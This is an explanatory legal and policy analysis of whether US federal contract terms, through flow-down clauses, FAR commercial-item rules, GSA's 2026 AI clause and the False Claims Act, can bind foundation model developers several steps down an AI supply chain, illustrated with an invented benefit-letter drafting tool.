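# Can government contract terms carry safety requirements down the AI supply chain?

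## Who stands between a government buyer and the developer of the model it uses?

Governments buy goods and services from private companies through public procurement, and a government that buys on a large scale can attach conditions to its purchases. US agencies now do this for artificial intelligence, with rules about where data may go, how the software must behave and what the seller must disclose. The company that accepts those conditions often did not make the most important part of the product. Many AI applications run on a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that can serve many different uses. The model developer, which trains the model and decides how it behaves and when it changes, may never have signed anything with the government.

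This division of labour is normal. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a common process in which a base model is trained on a large dataset, then trained further on specialised data to make a tool for one field, such as an app that summarises doctors' visits. The toolmaker saves the cost of training a powerful model from scratch, but a safety term must then pass through companies that sign different agreements and control different parts of the tool.

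### The parties and what they sign

The agency is the office that needs the software, and it signs the prime contract with a company called the prime contractor. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), for which Congress's audit office examined 13 AI purchases and 44 related contracts and agreements, describes several ways an agency can buy AI. It can order from a catalogue of preapproved vendors that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, maintains. It can also place an order under a standing agreement or award a new contract. The agency sees the finished product and whatever documents the seller provides. It controls its own data, how its staff use the output and, in principle, the contract terms. In some of the cases GAO describes, however, vendors brought AI to agencies that had set no specific AI requirements. Those agencies had probably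 not written safety requirements for it either.

The prime contractor may be a large IT services firm that assembles a whole system, or a reseller that passes on other companies' software and handles the orders and invoices. A reseller has little or no influence over how the software works, yet it has promised the government that the software will meet the contract's terms. According to MeriTalk, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, holds that developers will need to work with resellers when agencies buy AI through them.

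An application maker often sits between the prime contractor and the model's developer, though one company can be both prime contractor and application maker. The application maker turns a general model into a tool for one job. It writes the standing instructions sent with every request, connects the model to the customer's documents and adds filters. It picks the model and can usually swap it for another. In most arrangements it can also see what users type and what the model returns.

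The application maker's agreement with the prime contractor can be a subcontract or a commercial licence. Under a subcontract, the application maker agrees to supply something for this particular government contract. Under a commercial licence, it sells the prime contractor the same product it sells to everybody else, on much the same standard terms. GAO notes that recent changes to federal procurement rules generally require agencies to buy commercial products when possible. A good deal of the software in a government system therefore comes with terms that its seller wrote for the general market.

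Someone also has to run the model on servers with specialised chips. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) separates the companies that create a model from those that host it and those that use it. The cloud host signs a services agreement with the application maker or the agency and, if it doesn't own the model, a licence with the developer. It controls access to the machines and their records but has no say in how the developer trained the model.

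What the developer can see depends on how it releases its model. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a developer can publish the complete model, sell restricted access through an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another), or form an exclusive partnership with another firm. The developer alone decides how to train the model. It typically sells access on standard commercial terms, which include a usage policy setting out its rules on what customers may do with the model. Those rules pass from the developer towards the government, in the opposite direction to the government's own terms.

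Government terms usually reach subcontractors through a flow-down clause, a term in the prime contract that the prime contractor must repeat in its contracts with subcontractors. If an agency forbids the prime contractor to store data abroad, a flow-down clause obliges the contractor to obtain the same promise from its suppliers. GSA's AI clause is an ambitious example. According to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, the June 2026 draft extended to developers and others "who may not be party to the prime contract". Including such a clause in the prime contract does not settle whether it legally binds those companies.

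A clause moves "down the chain" when it passes from the government through the prime contractor towards the model developer. Research on AI supply chains labels the directions the other way round. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls an organisation upstream if it provides inputs that another organisation needs, so the developer is upstream of the government and a clause that goes down the chain is moving upstream in the paper's terms.

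Examples of buyers reaching a model through an intermediary are easy to find. In one link that Cen and colleagues extracted from public documents, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's cloud. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) mentions press reports that the Defense Department used Anthropic's model Claude through the department's contract with the software company Palantir.

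The supply chain extends beyond the developer, because developers use other models to generate, label and filter their training data. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced the ancestry of 15 foundation model families by hand and recorded 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps back from the finished model. Faults can pass through these dependencies. *Model Maps* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude 4 was accidentally trained on false statements that Claude 3 had generated, and then reproduced them.

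### One benefit letter, three arrangements

In an invented example, a benefits agency must explain its decisions to claimants by letter. It signs a prime contract for a tool that drafts the letters. The prime contractor gets the tool from an application maker, and the tool runs on a foundation model that another company trained. A caseworker enters a claimant's name, income and the decision; the tool puts these into a prompt, the model returns a draft, and the caseworker corrects and sends it. The prime contract contains a rule that no company may train a model on claimants' data.

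In variant A, the developer hosts the model. The application maker has accepted the developer's commercial terms and sends every prompt to the developer's servers, so the claimant's income goes to a company that has no contract with the agency. The rule against training protects the claimant only if the developer has accepted it or makes the same promise in its standard terms. The developer can also replace or adjust the model while the contract runs, so a tool that passed the agency's tests in March may be running on a changed model in June. Hong and colleagues class closed models as "dynamic" for this reason.

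In variant B, a cloud company hosts the model under a licence from the developer, and the developer sees neither the prompts nor the letters. The rule against training now matters mainly for the cloud company. This arrangement adds a contract to the chain, and the application maker may never deal with the developer. But the developer still trained the model and produces its new versions, so questions about how the model came to behave as it does have to go through the cloud company to reach anyone who can answer them.

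In variant C, the application maker downloads an open-weight model and runs it on machines it owns or rents. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model, but its training code and data are not public. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) describes a parallel in health care, where a hospital trust hosts an open-weight model itself to summarise clinical notes because patient records may not go to an external provider. The downloaded copy stays the same until the application maker changes it. The developer receives no data and probably does not know the agency exists. Its only agreement with the application maker is the licence it published with the model.

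Flow-down clauses are most awkward in Variant C. The Professional Services Council, a trade association of government contractors, urged GSA to address what it called unworkable flow-down obligations for the developers of open-weight models (PSC, 2026). Its members have an interest in the matter because they would have to obtain the developers' promises. Still, a developer that gave its model away seems to have little reason to sign new terms for a letter-drafting tool it has never heard of.

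### Four kinds of safety requirement

"Safety" covers several demands in these contracts, and they fall on different companies.

Data protection requirements govern who may read, keep or train on the agency's inputs and outputs, while security requirements concern break-ins and outages. Brookings describes the processes federal agencies already use for these requirements, which include FedRAMP, for authorising cloud services, and the authorization to operate, which an agency grants after a security assessment at one point in time. That authorization may cover a larger system that includes the AI as one component. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) examined what agencies had reported about authorizations and could not tell whether anyone had reviewed the AI itself.

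A buyer also needs testing and disclosure to judge the model's behaviour. An agency can test for itself whether a benefit letter states the right amount and doesn't invent a legal ground, at least in the cases it thinks to try. For the model's wider record, it needs documents such as a model card. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) explains that this card comes from the developer and summarises the training process, known risks and test scores. OMB tells agencies to request information about models inside other software too, but concedes that the amount available varies. It expects more "from sources closer to the original LLM developer", in a passage reproduced in the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of foundation model that produces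 text). Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* says the guidance encourages agencies to set up their own due diligence procedures for open-source models.

The developer's training and release practices are a separate category, which includes the data it uses, the dangers it tests for before release, how it guards the model against theft, and when it decides that a model is too risky to publish. These decisions affect every customer, and the developer may have made them years before the agency's request. A single rule can cover both a model's behaviour and its developer's practices. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires models to be neutral and nonpartisan, which a buyer can at least probe by asking the model questions. It also bars developers from intentionally encoding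 partisan judgments into a model's outputs, but only the developer can vouch for its intentions.

The table shows who would have to act, for each kind of requirement, in the benefit-letter example.

| Requirement | A: developer hosts | B: cloud company hosts | C: downloaded open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting data | Application maker and developer | Application maker and cloud host | Application maker, plus any firm that rents it servers |
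| Securing systems | Application maker and developer | Application maker and cloud host | Application maker, plus any firm that rents it servers |
| Testing, disclosure and behaviour of the model | Application maker for the letters, developer for the model | Application maker for the letters, developer for the model | Application maker, with whatever the developer has published |
| Training and release practices | Developer | Developer | Developer, before the download |

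So far, few contract provisions cover most of this, at least in the US states. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) reports on thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate made up 77% of the provisions, while transparency accounted for 5.3%, cybersecurity for 3.0%, and fairness and accountability for 2.4%.

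### How much government AI rests on other companies' models

The US federal inventory of AI uses is the best public record, but it is not enough to answer the question. Das and colleagues counted 3,611 uses in the inventory for 2025, up from 2,133 for 2024 and 710 for 2023. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). For other agencies, the fields in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) cover whether the agency bought or built the system and the name of the vendor, but not the underlying model or its developer.

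The inventory does show how often contractors take part. Among entries required to record who developed the use, Das and colleagues found that contractors developed 37.3%, agencies on their own 34.1%, and the two together 26.1%. *From the firm- to the application-level* reports nearly the same split and adds that only 44% of all entries record the source. Brookings puts contractor involvement at about 63% overall and 72% among fully deployed uses.

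These percentages can overstate or understate dependence on outside models. A contractor may have built a small statistical model without using a foundation model. An agency that wrote its own chatbot on top of a rented model can truthfully report in-house development. The share of generative AI is a better but still rough indicator, since federal agencies do not generally train large language models from scratch. Generative AI made up 37% of the 1,140 entries that *From the firm- to the application-level* could classify by purpose, technology and source. Most of those uses probably rely on a model that another organisation trained.

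Product names show the same pattern. Government Executive counted 102 uses that ran on a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 that named Claude. Federal employees also use the developers' own products. FedScoop reported in 2026 that millions of them had been using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under GSA's OneGov deals, which set common software prices for all agencies. The map by Cen and colleagues draws on more than 13,000 public documents and covers about 9,700 organisations. It can help to trace who supplies whom, but it leaves out private deals, so it would probably miss a subcontract for a benefits tool, which is unlikely to make the news.

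Agencies disclose the least about the most common tools. OMB lets them report twenty everyday uses of commercial AI in bulk, in a separate file, unless a use counts as high-impact. Das and colleagues found that 37 of 45 agencies named Copilot in that file, with no information about the data or oversight involved. One of the twenty uses is "generating first drafts of documents", which could describe the benefit-letter tool. For that use, the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists the product as M365 Copilot and the number of licences or users as between 1 and 100.

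## Does a clause in the prime contract bind the model developer?

A clause in the prime contract does not by itself bind the model developer. A contract binds the parties that sign it, and a party normally needs that direct relationship, called privity, to enforce the contract against another. In the benefit-letter example, the agency has privity only with the prime contractor. If claimants' data end up in a training set, the agency can withhold payment from the prime contractor or sue it, but it has no contract claim against a developer that dealt only with the application maker.

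The ban on training binds the developer only if every contract between the prime contractor and the developer repeats it. The prime contractor has to write the ban into its agreement with the application maker, and the application maker has to get the same promise from the developer. If the application maker accepts a promise of reasonable care with customer data instead, the developer owes only reasonable care, whatever the prime contractor promised the agency.

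Even if every contract down to the developer includes the clause, the developer owes its promise to the application maker, which may not want to sue a supplier it needs. A subcontract can let the government enforce the clause itself, as an intended third-party beneficiary. But courts look for clear evidence that both signatories meant to give the government that right, and standard software terms often exclude it.

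The distance between the government and subcontractors is partly deliberate. Under the overhauled subcontracting rules in the Department of Energy's *Part 44* (2026), a contracting officer, the official who signs for the government, may not consent to a subcontract that would oblige the officer to deal directly with the subcontractor. Consent does not mean approval of the subcontract's terms, and prime contracts for commercial products and services are exempt from the consent requirement. Schwabe's *Part 44* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new wording, shows that officers reviewing a subcontract previously had to ask whether the contractor had "adequately and reasonably translated prime contract technical requirements into subcontract requirements". The overhaul removed that question and the rest of the checklist, leaving a general review of risk and business judgment.

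### Mandatory and voluntary flow-down

A prime contractor must include any flow-down clause from the prime contract in its contracts with suppliers. It can also choose to pass on other terms, because it is answerable for a supplier's failure and wants the supplier to share the cost. A supplier that signs is equally bound by both kinds of term. If the supplier refuses a voluntary term, the prime contractor can leave it out and carry the risk itself, but hiring the supplier without a mandatory clause would breach the prime contract.

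US law limits which contract clauses must flow down to subcontractors that supply commercial products and services, roughly those sold on the ordinary market. Congress began exempting these products and services from many government-specific requirements in 1994 to give agencies better access to that market, according to the Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations (2018), which reviewed defence purchasing law. Developers sell most access to foundation models on the ordinary market.

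The main limit is in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. Its clause *52.244-6 Subcontracts for Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2025) has 24 entries for terms that a contractor must put into commercial subcontracts, some only under certain conditions. They cover matters such as business ethics, whistleblowers, human trafficking and American-flagged ships, but none concerns the safety of an AI model. The nearest requires basic safeguards for contractors' information systems, but it exempts commercially available off-the-shelf items, which are products sold in substantial quantities and supplied to the government unmodified. As the panel points out, that category excludes services, so a packaged copy of a model might be exempt from the safeguards when a hosted model would not be.

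Several entries are on the list because Congress legislated against a particular supplier, such as ByteDance or the Russian security firm Kaspersky. Congress could add an AI safety term in the same way. Without such a law, the clause still lets a contractor pass on "a minimal number of additional clauses necessary to satisfy its contractual obligations". An AI safety term would normally have to reach a developer under that permission, by negotiation.

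### What the FAR overhaul and the defence acts changed

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) used to cover commercial subcontracts in two separate clauses. Under its *44.403 Contract clause*, 52.244-6 went only into prime contracts that were not themselves commercial. Commercial prime contracts used 52.212-5, which had its own list of terms to pass on to subcontractors. Mondaq's *FAR Council Issues Rewrites to FAR Parts 8 and 12* reports that the August 2025 rewrite deleted 52.212-5. The Department of Energy text now puts 52.244-6 into both kinds of prime contract.

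The overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation also changed the policy behind the list. The older text requires only the listed clauses in commercial subcontracts, "notwithstanding any other clause in the prime contract", and lets agencies add others only to reflect their own statutes. A contractor whose agency had inserted an unlisted flow-down clause could cite that sentence and decline to pass the clause on. The overhauled version drops the sentence and forbids officials to require an unlisted clause of commercial suppliers. That prohibition is an instruction to officials, so a contractor that has already signed an unlisted clause has arguably lost its best defence, even though the new wording looks stricter.

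The older policy also allowed clauses that officials had found consistent with customary commercial practice, but the overhaul removed this wording too. A ban on training on customers' data could have met that test if developers already promised this to their business customers, but a duty to disclose how a developer chose its training data probably could not have.

Virtually all agencies have adopted the overhauled text, but only as a temporary departure from the codified rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, published formal proposals for these parts on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 19 October, but gave no date for final rules. Under an earlier round of proposals, covered in the firm's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, the council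 would periodically ask the public whether clauses not required by statute or executive order should expire. A safety clause in the FAR would face this review unless a statute or executive order required it.

Defence purchasing has slowly moved in the same direction. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2017 contained a section on laws and regulations that should not apply to commercial items. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2018) proposed rules to carry it out, and the final rule came in November 2023. Under the resulting clause, a contractor "shall not include" the terms of FAR or defence clauses in commercial subcontracts, with certain exceptions. The consultancy Redstone GCI calls the wording confusing in *DoD Creates Confusion Related to Commercial Subcontracts*, and it is hard to reconcile with the FAR, which lets contractors choose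 to add a few clauses. A contractor could presumably still negotiate a safety promise in its own words.

The commercial category also became wider in February 2026, when the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began applying new rules. Its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* (2026) lets officials treat whatever a "nontraditional" defence contractor supplies as commercial, even if it does not meet the usual definition. A company is nontraditional if it has not recently held a defence contract under the government's full cost-accounting standards, which is probably true of many AI companies.

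### Is the developer a subcontractor at all?

A flow-down clause applies to subcontractors, and the law is unsettled on whether that includes a company that sells the same model to everybody. Under the Department of Energy text, any company that sells goods or services to the prime contractor or to another subcontractor can count as a subcontractor. The text defines a subcontract more narrowly, requiring the supplies or services to be "for performance of a prime contract or a subcontract".

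On one reading, the developer in variant A is easily a subcontractor. Its model drafts every letter, the prime contractor could not deliver the tool without it, and the definition covers ordinary purchase orders, so a standard-form contract can count as a subcontract. On the other reading, the developer is a general supplier, much like an electricity company, which nobody would call a subcontractor for the letters. The application maker accepted the developer's terms before the agency's contract existed and pays one bill covering all its customers, and the developer can't tell which requests come from the benefits agency.

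In the defence authorization act for 2018, Congress amended the statute that determines which procurement laws apply to commercial subcontracts. The amended definition of "subcontract" excludes agreements for commodities that a contractor buys for use in several contracts, with the government and with others, and that are not identifiable with any particular contract. This describes a general model licence fairly well if access to software is a commodity, which the amendment doesn't settle. Other statutes may give a different answer. The Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations complained of "dozens of unique definitions" of subcontract and subcontractor.

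One court based its answer on the work the supplier did. In *UPMC Braddock v. Harris* (2013), three hospitals treated federal employees under agreements with a health plan, which had a contract with the government's personnel office. That prime contract excluded medical providers from its definition of subcontractor. The federal district court in Washington nevertheless held that the hospitals were subcontractors under equal-opportunity rules, because they delivered the care that the health plan had sold to the government. A developer whose model writes the letters is in a similar position. An appeals court later vacated the decision as moot, so it carries little weight as precedent. GSA has tried to avoid this uncertainty by defining "subcontractor" in its draft AI clause.

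### Why courts rarely supply a missing clause

If someone in the chain omits a mandatory clause, a court could in theory read it into the contract. The Christian doctrine allows this for prime contracts. It is named after *G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), a case about housing for soldiers at Fort Polk. The Army cancelled the project when it deactivated the base, and the contractor's side claimed the profits it would have made. The regulations required a clause letting the government terminate for its own convenience, which would have excluded those profits. The contract didn't contain that clause, but the Court of Claims treated it as if it did.

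Later decisions apply the doctrine only to clauses that are mandatory and that express a significant or deeply ingrained strand of procurement policy. In *K-Con v. Secretary of the Army* (2018), for example, the federal appeals court for government contracts applied it to requirements for payment and performance bonds in construction, which go back many decades. It would be hard to show that an AI clause from 2026 meets the second condition, even in a prime contract.

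The *Christian* doctrine is harder to apply to a subcontract. Part of its reasoning is that officials may not waive a binding regulation by leaving it out of a contract, and no official signs a subcontract. In *Energy Labs v. Edwards Engineering* (2015), a federal court in Illinois declined to extend the doctrine to a subcontract. *UPMC Braddock*, by contrast, held that the equal-opportunity clauses bound the hospitals by operation of law, but the regulations there expressly made the clause part of every covered subcontract, whether or not anyone had written it in. Most clauses have no such provision. The commercial rules weaken the argument further, since a court can hardly treat a clause as mandatory in a commercial subcontract if the FAR forbids officials to require it there.

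### What the government can do about a breach

If a developer trains on the claimants' data after all, the agency can terminate the prime contract for cause or for convenience. Termination for convenience requires no fault, but the government must pay for work already done. The agency can also claim damages from the prime contractor. Termination may remove the tool from the agency's offices without changing the developer's conduct.

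The prime contractor then has to recover its losses from the application maker, and the application maker from the developer, each under its own agreement. Commercial licences usually cap the supplier's liability, and a supplier that never accepted the term has not breached it. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell commercial products to the government, argues that its members cannot impose duties on model providers whose standard terms rule them out. It asked GSA for a safe harbour when a provider refuses to change those terms or disclose information. The complaint is fair, but under the safe harbour no company would be liable when the requirement was not met.

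Agencies can also reach companies further down the supply chain by excluding them. An agency can debar a company from future government contracts and subcontracts, and a serious violation of an existing contract or subcontract is one of the grounds. The agency has little basis for using that ground against a developer that accepted no safety term. The Pentagon has a separate power to keep suppliers out of its systems over supply chain risk, and the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) sets out the conditions. The power covers national security systems, and the risk must be that an adversary could sabotage or subvert one. Officials must determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must notify Congress. The power does not cover a routine benefits tool or an ordinary breach of a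 safety term.

### Liability without a contract: the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act avoids the privity problem because the duty comes from a statute. It applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the government, causes someone else to submit one, or makes a false statement material to one. A defendant owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each violation. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery. The Justice Department has used the Act to obtain cybersecurity settlements from contractors.

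*United States v. Bornstein* (1976) is the leading example of a subcontractor's liability. The government's contract for radio kits required electron tubes of a specified military quality. A subcontractor sent the prime contractor falsely marked tubes, and the prime contractor billed the government for them. The subcontractor had no contract with the government and had sent it no invoice. The Supreme Court nevertheless treated it as settled that a subcontractor is liable if it causes a prime contractor to submit a false claim.

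The dispute was over the amount. The Court imposed three penalties, one for each shipment, instead of 35, because the Act penalises a defendant for its own acts. It also held that courts must multiply the government's damages before deducting any compensation the prime contractor has paid, so the prime contractor's payment did not erase the subcontractor's liability.

To win a similar case against a model developer, the government would first have to prove a falsehood. If the developer told the application maker that it did not train on customers' prompts, but did, the case would closely resemble the one about the tubes. A developer that promised nothing has not lied by ignoring a clause in someone else's contract. Silence can sometimes be enough, though. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a bill can mislead if it makes specific representations about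 a service but does not disclose that an important requirement was breached. The company most exposed to this theory is the one that sends or shapes the bill, which is seldom the developer.

The government must also prove knowledge, which includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. It need not prove a specific intent to defraud. The Court held in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed, so a company can't rely on a reasonable reading of the rules that it thought of afterwards. In *Allison Engine v. United States ex rel. Sanders* (2008), a case about generators for Navy destroyers, the Court required proof that a subcontractor meant its false statement to influence the government's own decision to pay. Congress rewrote that part of the Act in 2009, making the test somewhat easier to meet for subcontractors.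 A developer that had no idea a government agency was at the end of the chain would still have a good defense to the charge that it knowingly caused a false claim.

The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it tends to influence payment or could do so. *Escobar* makes this a demanding test. An agency cannot make a requirement material just by labelling it a condition of payment, and if it pays in full while knowing of a breach, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that wants to rely on an AI safety term therefore has to enforce it. If it learns in March that the developer has withheld its test results and keeps paying until December, it will struggle to argue that the results were material.

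### Where the obligation stops in the benefit-letter example

In variant A, where the developer hosts the model, the prime contract binds the prime contractor, and a properly drafted subcontract binds the application maker. The obligation usually doesn't reach the developer, because the application maker accepted the developer's standard terms and had little power to change them. Even if those terms rule out training on customers' data, the application maker is the only company that can enforce that promise, and the developer may have reserved the right to revise its terms. Standard terms are less likely to include a duty to disclose training methods or test results.

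When a cloud company hosts the model, as in variant B, the answer depends on the requirement. The ban on training only has to bind the cloud company, which may well agree to it if it sells to governments. A requirement about how the developer trained or tested the model has to go into the licence between the cloud company and the developer. That licence covers all the cloud company's customers, and the two companies are unlikely to renegotiate it for one benefits agency. So the obligation stops at the cloud company, which can make promises about its servers but has to rely on what the developer tells it about the model.

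In variant C, the chain of contracts ends with the application maker, which downloaded the model and runs it. The developer's published licence permits use of the model, typically without any warranty, and a download does not commit the developer to anything new. This hardly matters for data protection, which the application maker controls, but no one bound by the contracts controls how the model was trained. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software companies, shares the Professional Services Council's objection to flow-down for open-weight developers. It adds that contractors cannot audit a third party's training decisions, which is true even though its members have an interest in the matter. An application maker that certifies how someone else trained a model, without being able to check, risks False Claims Act liability itself, because reckless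 disregard counts as knowledge.

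## How far down the chain does the US government's AI clause reach?

In 2026, GSA tried three ways of extending its AI terms beyond the prime contractor. All three versions of the clause are numbered 552.239-7001 in the General Services Administration Acquisition Regulation (GSAR), the agency's supplement to the FAR. The March draft made the prime contractor responsible for every company behind an AI system, and the June draft gave each type of company its own clause to accept. The final text, issued in late September, covers a supplier only if it handles the government's data. The clause therefore probably doesn't cover a developer that trains a model but never receives that data.

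### From "Service Provider" to subcontractor

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required contracting officers to insert the clause in all solicitations and contracts for AI capabilities. It defined the contractor as the company that signs directly with GSA, and called companies further down the supply chain "Service Providers". According to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, that term covered anyone who directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed an AI system, whether or not they were a subcontractor. The contractor was responsible for their compliance with the entire clause.

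Baker Botts' *GSA's new AI clause* gives the example of a 200-employee company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs through GSA's catalogue. The company would have had to certify that its model provider complied with every provision, although its only agreement with that provider was a set of non-negotiable online terms. This version had the widest reach on paper, but it put no duty on the developer. If the developer broke a rule, the agency could have pursued the small company, which would usually have had no matching claim against the developer.

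Suppliers also disliked other terms in the March draft. It gave the government an irrevocable licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose", a phrase close to the "any lawful use" term in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It also banned foreign AI, using the definition of American systems in M-25-22, an OMB memo on buying AI. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA contractors* points out that the ban covered every component, so an open-source model from abroad would have disqualified a product.

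GSA (2026) published the second draft in June to collect comments before deciding on its next step. The draft replaced the "Service Provider" with four roles: developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider. Each role had a separate flow-down clause with duties fitted to its work. The prime contractor would now have to get the developer to agree to the developer's clause. Jenner & Block thought the draft still left prime contractors with the burden of securing compliance from providers with which they might have no direct contract.

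GSA also withdrew the broad licence in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several new protections for contractors, including a trade-secret exception to the documentation duties and a chance to correct a breach before the government terminates for cause. PSC welcomed the narrower licence and the replacement of the foreign ban with risk-based screening.

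The final text has no separate roles. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a firm counts as a subcontractor only if it both furnishes goods or services connected with the contract, to the prime contractor or a subcontractor, and "processes, transmits, or handles Government Data".

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | All contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts where an LLM processes Government Data | Purchases where an LLM is a material feature and Government Data goes in or comes out |
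| Companies below the prime contractor | Any "Service Provider", subcontractor or not | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Suppliers that handle Government Data |
| Method | Prime contractor answers for them | A separate flow-down clause for each role | One flow-down clause, with attestations |
| Foreign models | Banned | Screening based on risk | Rules on origin and control, with exceptions for some open models |

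### Which purchases the final text covers

The clause applies to chatbots, document tools, agentic systems (which carry out tasks in several steps) and similar products. It does not apply if the contractor uses a model only on its internal systems. According to Alston & Bird, the June draft defined Government Data as everything the government submits to the model and everything the model generates in performing the contract. The final definition leaves out technical information that the system generates about itself. The benefit-letter tool is clearly covered, since it uses the claimant's income to draft a letter.

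The clause is also limited because it belongs to GSA. GSA adopted it as a class deviation, an approved departure from its own regulation that an agency can use before formal rulemaking. GSA's senior procurement executive approves these deviations in a memo, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), which applies them to GSA's contracting activities. The clause reaches other agencies when they order through GSA's catalogue or its other shared contracts. If the benefits agency awards its own contract instead, the clause does not apply automatically. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), a FedScoop article, reported that some companies told GSA during the comment period that they might seek government work elsewhere.

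### What the prime contractor has to do

The prime contractor must put the clause into the relevant subcontracts and make "best efforts" to conduct due diligence when it selects and oversees subcontractors. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) presents this as stricter than the June draft's plain "due diligence". It could as easily be looser, because a contractor that fails to conduct due diligence can defend itself by describing what it tried, whereas under the June draft the failure itself would be a breach.

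To demonstrate compliance, the contractor needs records of its due diligence, evidence of the flow-downs, and attestations from subcontractors (signed statements that they meet the requirements). An attestation also gives the government a statement to compare with the developer's conduct, which it would need for a case under the False Claims Act. GSA's regulation generally bars the agency from requiring contractors to provide certifications unless a statute allows it. GSA may have avoided that limit by relying on attestations from subcontractors, though a contractor could argue that these attestations are certifications in all but name.

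A contractor that finds a material violation of the clause has 72 hours to notify the contracting officer. It has seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens the model's guardrails, makes its answers less truthful or materially increases bias. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm it found. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a technology commentator's reading of the clause, notes that the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change. A prime contractor that resells someone else's model may therefore identify a change weeks after the developer made it and still report it on time.

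When a contractor replaces a model, it must also use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company controls the retirement, the contractor must instead pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available. Zava gives the current example of Anthropic, which told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet on 30 November. Those 61 days leave room for a 30-day trial, but Anthropic chose the date, and a contractor that depended on the model could not have extended it.

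For agentic systems, the contractor must supply a summary of the system's steps, such as which model handled a request and which documents the system retrieved, but only for steps the system performs and records. If a required function doesn't exist when the contract begins, the contractor may offer an interim method while it tries to build the function. When the contract ends, the contractor must delete Government Data and custom work, including any model weights it adjusted for the agency, unless the government directs otherwise in writing.

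The agency has two powers that do not depend on the developer's signature. It may run automated benchmarks on the product as its own staff use it, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for this. It may also suspend use of the model "at any time". Under the June draft, a suspension lasted only "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". An agency that finds false legal grounds in its benefit letters can stop using the tool the same day, whoever trained the model. The loss of business gives the application maker a reason to press the developer or change models.

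According to Will, the amount a contractor owes for decommissioning a system after termination for cause is capped at 25% of the affected order's value. On a $2 million order, the contractor would owe at most $500,000 of those costs.

### What precedence over commercial terms achieves

Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts by clicking a button or just visiting a website. Software companies often write such terms to bind end users directly. If a caseworker clicked to accept a policy that let the developer keep every prompt, the agency could still rely on the clause against the prime contractor.

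That protection is limited because the clause overrides an agreement only between parties bound by the clause. The licence between the application maker and the developer stands unchanged until they amend it or the developer accepts the flow-down. If that licence allows the developer to review prompts for misuse and the clause doesn't, the prime contractor cannot cite the licence to the agency as an excuse. The developer can still rely on the licence against the application maker, so the companies between the agency and the developer are left with conflicting terms.

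### Is a developer that never handles Government Data covered?

The flow-down paragraph does not reach a developer that licenses its model to a cloud company and never sees a prompt. It requires the prime contractor to pass the clause to subcontractors that perform AI design, development, deployment, or operation and monitoring for a model that processes Government Data. Read alone, that seems to cover model developers, since training a model is development on any ordinary reading. But the definition of a subcontractor also requires the company to handle Government Data, which this developer does not do.

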